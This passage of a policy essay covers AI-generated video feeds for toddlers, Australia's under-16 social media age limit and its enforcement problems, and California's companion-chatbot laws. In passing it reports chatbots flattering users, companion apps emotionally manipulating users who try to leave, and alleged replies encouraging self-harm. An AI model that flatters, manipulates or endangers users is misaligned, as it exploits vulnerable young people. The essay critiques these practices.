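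Parents can now limit time on YouTube Shorts, but Franz said that as of July they could not filter out AI-generated videos, even on YouTube Kids.

### What changes when a feed makes its own videos

Sora, Vibes and YouTube all select from existing videos. A feed that generated new videos for each viewer would never run out, and it could change the videos themselves as well as their order.

The endless supply of AI-made videos probably adds less to a feed's appeal than one might expect. Suppose the appeal of videos to one child follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 100 random videos would be about 2.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each hundredfold increase adds less than the one before, and YouTube already has an enormous number of videos. The extra supply may do more harm by taking views from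 better programmes, which Radesky expects to happen as cheaply made videos multiply.

Tuning the video itself could have a much larger effect than choosing among existing videos. If a four-year-old lingers on hatching eggs, YouTube can find her more videos with eggs in them. A feed that generated its own videos could add an egg just when she usually looks away, check whether she kept watching, and adjust the next video. A company could train a video model on viewing time much as companies train chatbots on people's ratings.

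YouTube channels already do a slower version of this when they copy whatever got the most views, but they learn from the whole audience rather than one child. Some of the technology for personalized versions already exists. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (July 2026) says its image generator draws on Instagram for social context. Axios' *Meta and OpenAI lean into social AI video* (2025) predicted that AI's persuasiveness and tendency to please users could make social feeds much more compelling. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it in young viewers.

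Cost is one obstacle to generating new videos for each child. If a ten-second clip cost 10 cents to generate, 15 minutes of new clips would cost $9, far more than advertisers would pay to reach that child. The same clip would cost almost nothing per view if 100,000 people watched it, so companies have good reason to keep reusing videos until generation becomes much cheaper.

People may also get bored of AI-made feeds. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asks whether short video can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot, and teenagers care a great deal about what their friends post. Sora's loss of half its users fits that doubt, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI said it hadn't tuned the feed to keep people watching. Toddlers are less interested in who made a video, so this boredom is less likely to protect them.

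### Which social media lessons apply to young viewers

Autoplay and ranking raise the same problems whether a person or a model made the video. If anything, autoplay matters more for toddlers, who can't be expected to decide when they've watched enough.

Defaults matter too. Sora's scroll limit was on unless a parent lifted it, whereas teenagers could override TikTok's themselves. But defaults for children's accounts don't help a child who uses an adult's account. Allison Sims, a mother interviewed by the New York Times, used to hand her two-year-old an iPad with her own YouTube account, and the girl soon learned to scroll through Shorts. Turning off autoplay after any video aimed at toddlers would protect a child like her on any account.

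The biggest gap in the evidence is what young children watch and what they learn from it. Radesky's research group already asks parents of toddlers to send links to the videos their children have watched, so it could count how many are AI-generated. That would be more informative than another test of a new account. To measure what children learn, researchers could randomly assign preschoolers to watch the same story either as a typical AI-generated video or as a version with the same pace and effects but no impossible events. They could then ask the children what happened in the story and which animals hatch from eggs.

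## Age limits and chatbot laws in Australia and the United States

Unlike a settlement, which binds only the company that signs it, a law can cover a whole industry. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media services. California lets teenagers use chatbots but regulates how chatbots interact with them. Both approaches respond to failures on social media. Australia's experience so far shows that an age limit does little when companies barely check ages.

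### How Australia's age limit works

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) lists ten services that the regulator considers covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty for breaking the age limit. Parents can't waive it, although they can waive Meta's new time limit in the United States. Companies choose how to check ages, but eSafety has told them that asking for a birthday isn't enough. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, or about US$35 million.

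The law is meant to avoid a familiar failure, since Instagram's own minimum age didn't keep Kaley out.

Australia's age limit applies only to accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. The company then has less history for personalising her feed, but she can keep scrolling. A similar rule for chatbots would leave the same gap, because people can use ChatGPT without an account. However, a chatbot can't draw on last week's conversation with someone who isn't logged in, so it is probably harder to get attached to.

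### Millions of closed accounts, but few children gone

The first official figures, in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, show that companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts* quotes the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, saying that Australia has 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. That is nearly two removed accounts per child, so many were presumably duplicates or no longer in use. The total had passed 5 million by June 2026, including more than 750,000 on Facebook and Instagram by Meta's count.

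Surveys of children give a better picture. eSafety questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted service | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted service in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
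| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About a fifth fewer children had accounts, but most still used the services. Half of those who kept an account said that at least one platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Thirty-seven percent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which can make a phone appear to be in another country, and 11% had help from a parent.

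An independent study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents, most of them under 16, and more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted services after three months. The researchers also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, who should be nearly identical apart from the law. If the law worked well, social media use should jump at 16, but they found no clear jump.

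The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect a very large one, such as daily use of 90% on one side of the age limit and 45% on the other. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the law may have had some effect. But the groups were small, and the comparison at the age limit was the better test.

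eSafety found little or no change in children's wellbeing. This tells us almost nothing about whether social media harms them, because most were still using it. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, argues that the law hasn't had a proper test because platforms barely switched the checks on. The association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the children's answers support it.

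The change in what children believe about their peers may matter more than the early change in use, because leaving is easier for a child who doesn't think she is missing out. But eSafety had no comparison group, and the children were a few months older by the second survey, so the law may not explain the whole shift.

Parents also became less aware of their children's social media use. Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33%. Some parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem.

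Both studies cover only the first three months. Their 12-month surveys were scheduled for late 2026, so there is not yet good evidence on a full year.

### Why Australia has struggled to enforce the limit

By March 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Mediaweek (2026). eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator has to show a company failed to take reasonable steps, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. Finding a 13-year-old with an Instagram account therefore doesn't by itself prove that Meta broke the law.

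eSafety told a Senate inquiry that it was unlikely to win in court because it couldn't compel companies to hand over key documents. MLex (2026) reports that it still hadn't started penalty proceedings over the age limit by 19 August. The government had proposed in June to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and give eSafety power to demand those documents, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The second change is probably more useful, since a larger fine doesn't frighten a company that expects never to pay it.

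### Australia's separate rules for AI companions

The age limit doesn't cover AI companions. They fall under industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 and that took effect in March 2026. Companies whose chatbots can produce sexual material, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must keep it from under-18s and check ages where the risk is high. According to eSafety, the maximum penalty under a related set of codes, on unlawful material, was A$54.6 million in July.

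These codes are more like age checks for pornography sites than like the social media age limit. They address the most dangerous replies, such as those alleged in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. But they do little about emotional dependence, because a 14-year-old can still confide in a companion chatbot every night as long as the chatbot avoids the listed subjects.

Some people worried that children who lost social media would turn to chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. This is mildly reassuring, but only about 13% of the children went from having a social media account to having none, so a shift among them would have been hard to detect.

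### California's first law on companion chatbots

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first enacted chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. The law requires a company to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The company must always disclose this to users it knows are minors.

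Those minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. This is a very weak copy of social media's screen-time reminders. Most teenagers don't chat long enough to see the chatbot reminder, and Meta's settlement requires a pause after only 15 minutes.

Companies must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report how many referrals they make. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have made companies count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That count would have helped to test claims like those of Adam Raine's family.

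Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Kaley's lawyers had to rely on general duties of care, but a family suing under SB 243 can point to a specific duty the company neglected.

The biggest weakness is the word "knows", because a company that never checks ages knows of few minors and so has few duties to them. The federal children's privacy law has long had a similar problem on general-audience websites, where it protects children under 13 only if the company actually knows their age.

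### The veto of AB 1064 and the 2026 laws

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this could amount to a total ban for minors. His concern had merit, because a language model generates each reply anew and no company can promise that it will never write something harmful.

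The legislature tried again with SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, together with 12 other bills on children's safety online. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Its text draws heavily on social media (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

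| What Adam's Law requires for under-18s | Social media measure or failure behind it |
|---|---|
| One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Daily limits such as the one Meta accepted |
| Push notifications off by default | Notifications that brought teenagers back to Instagram |
| Memory of past conversations off by default, with some leeway from age 16 | Feeds that learn from everything a teenager has watched |
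| Measures to stop a chatbot discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns | Infinite scroll and autoplay, which removed stopping points |
| No advertising targeted with a child's conversations | Advertising based on users' behaviour |
| Risk assessments before release, and independent audits | Internal research that Meta kept to itself |
| Measures against excessive flattery, romantic interest and claims of emotion | No close precedent |

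Only a parent can change the defaults, which stay on if no parent links an account. This improves on controls that parents have to set up. But the two-hour limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager who reaches it on ChatGPT can switch to Gemini.

Under the text of the legislation, if a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company can alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This gives companies more choice than Lecher describes, who reports that they will have to alert parents. A company shouldn't alert a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, though it may know of that risk only if the child has mentioned it.

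The penalties could be far higher than Australia's. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million. Families can sue too, but only over actual harm.

The law is weaker because audits aren't due until 2029 and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from them until 2032. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the American Innovators Network had argued that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. The exemption eases that burden, but small companies make many of the companion apps, presumably including some of those that most often used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye.

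Adam's Law deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect users known to be minors. It sets no start date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, following California's usual practice. Most of the new protections don't start until 1 July, so for six months California will apparently not require even the three-hour reminders.

Newsom also signed AB 1709, which is closer to Australia's approach. It requires social media companies to either remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or bar under-16s from their services. Unlike Australia's law, it gives companies a reason to build a less absorbing version for younger teenagers. EFF had urged a veto, arguing that the bill defines those features so broadly that it amounts to a ban.

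### Federal inquiries and bills

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from them and limit harm to children. They included Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies and Google's parent company. Such an inquiry doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Its main advantage is that it can obtain information faster than the leaks and years of litigation that made Meta's internal research public.

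The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages. Its age limit is higher than Australia's.

Congress could also override state laws. It came close to barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order excluded child safety laws from those he wanted Congress to override. Laws like California's are therefore safer than most state AI laws, at least politically.

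### Bernstein's case for acting early

In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that a new technology is easiest to change before companies depend on its business model and users build their lives around it. Privacy experts proposed safer designs for social media years ago, but by the time legislators listened, the existing designs were well established. She thinks AI companions are not yet that established, and that waiting for full evidence would repeat the mistake.

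Bernstein identifies five approaches from social media law that legislators could reuse:

- a duty to design products with reasonable care, or to act in children's best interests
- restrictions on addictive features
- risk assessments and audits
- a higher minimum age
- parental consent and monitoring

She wrote before SB 243 became law, and California has since used versions of most of these. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law fits her theory that companies resist less when they have less to lose. OpenAI may also have a less flattering reason. It already offers teenage accounts, alerts and parental controls, so complying is easier for it than for a smaller rival.

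Her claim that AI companions aren't yet mainstream in youth culture is harder to accept given her own figure that 72% of teenagers have tried one, though she may be right that few are attached to them. General-purpose chatbots, which she also wants to regulate, are already an ordinary part of schoolwork.

Some of the five approaches carry over to chatbots better than others. Rules on notifications carry over well, because a message from a chatbot can interrupt a teenager's sleep just as one from Instagram can. Parental monitoring carries over poorly, as Bernstein recognises, because a conversation with a chatbot is private and involves no other child whose parents might notice it. A minimum age needs age checks to work, as Australia's experience has shown.

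Bernstein also accepts that early rules may sacrifice benefits nobody has discovered yet. She sensibly suggests that age limits could be temporary, but legislators are seldom quick to repeal child safety laws. It would be better to write an expiry date into the law, with an evaluation due before then.

I think her argument justifies rules that take little away from teenagers, but not a ban. Although social media's history shows that delaying regulation can cause harm, it doesn't show that every early restriction is worthwhile.

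### Age checks and privacy

To apply any rule for teenagers, a company must know which of its users are teenagers, and that usually means checking adults as well. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, some teenagers reported uploading selfies. A chatbot company that collects a face or an identity document could link it to conversations about illness, sex or suicide, so a leak would be more dangerous than one from a video app.

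Under California's approach, the phone's operating system or app store sends each app the user's age bracket, so the apps don't need to collect documents. This reveals very little about the user, but the bracket is based on a birth date that someone enters when setting up the device. If a child enters a false date or uses her mother's old phone, every app gets the wrong bracket. Australian children used similar methods to keep their social media accounts.

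A company can also avoid age checks by giving everyone the children's protections. Adults who wanted more than two hours a day would then have to prove their age, so the heaviest users would still give up some privacy. No method is private, accurate and effortless. For protections that burden users little, I would accept more errors in exchange for collecting less data.

### Free speech rulings

Australia's constitution doesn't explicitly protect freedom of speech, as Shepparton News notes, so a rule that is legal there may be struck down in the United States. In 2025 federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors' social media accounts. The Supreme Court upheld age checks in Texas that year, but only for sites with sexual material.

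Rules about design have done better in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts, which Meta later accepted in its settlement.

Those rulings suggest that Adam's Law's limits on notifications are fairly safe and its rules on what a chatbot may write are less so. A ban on "excessive praise" requires a court to decide how much praise is too much for, say, a 15-year-old's poem. A rule against claiming to be human is easier to defend, because the claim is false and the company uses it to sell a product. Bernstein does not address these constitutional questions, which is a significant gap in a plan for legislators. If a court strikes down one part of Adam's Law, the other parts can remain in effect.

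### Teenagers with nobody else to ask

EFF objects that age limits on social media cut young people off from essential information and experiences. In Australia, 65% of children told eSafety that the limit hadn't affected them, while a few found it harder to communicate or felt less connected. These results can't show whether EFF is right, because most children still had access, and overall percentages would not reveal a serious loss for a gay teenager in a small town who had found friends online.

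Macy Neyland, one of two Australian teenagers who challenged the law in the High Court, told Information Age that "driving us to fake profiles and VPNs" is bad safety policy. Barnes and colleagues found that 15% to 19% of under-16s had used fake accounts. A teenager who claims to be 25 loses whatever protections the service offers to children.

Both objections apply more strongly to the GUARD Act than to Adam's Law, which still lets teenagers talk to a chatbot for two hours a day and explicitly allows chatbots to give them information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But Adam's Law also lets a linked parent switch off access for a child under 16, and some of the teenagers who most need outside advice have parents who would do that.

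### Rules that miss ChatGPT

A law aimed only at apps sold as companions would miss most of the teenagers who confide in a chatbot, because far more of them use ChatGPT than Character.AI. Bernstein therefore wants laws to cover any chatbot with human-like features. California's SB 243 comes close. It covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, whatever their makers intended, and excludes only narrower tools such as customer service bots. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims thinks the law could affect chatbots that weren't designed for purely social use.

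A broad definition of a companion chatbot could restrict schoolwork. If ChatGPT counts as one, two hours of chemistry revision could use up a teenager's daily limit, although nobody thinks revising chemistry makes her emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But if OpenAI successfully argued that ChatGPT is mainly a homework tool, none of the protections would apply when she wrote to it about her parents' divorce. Legislators could avoid both problems by applying the time limit only to personal conversations and role-play, and applying the rules on notifications, flattery and self-harm to every chatbot that teenagers use. Software would sometimes misclassify a conversation, but a parent could easily correct it if it counted chemistry revision as personal.
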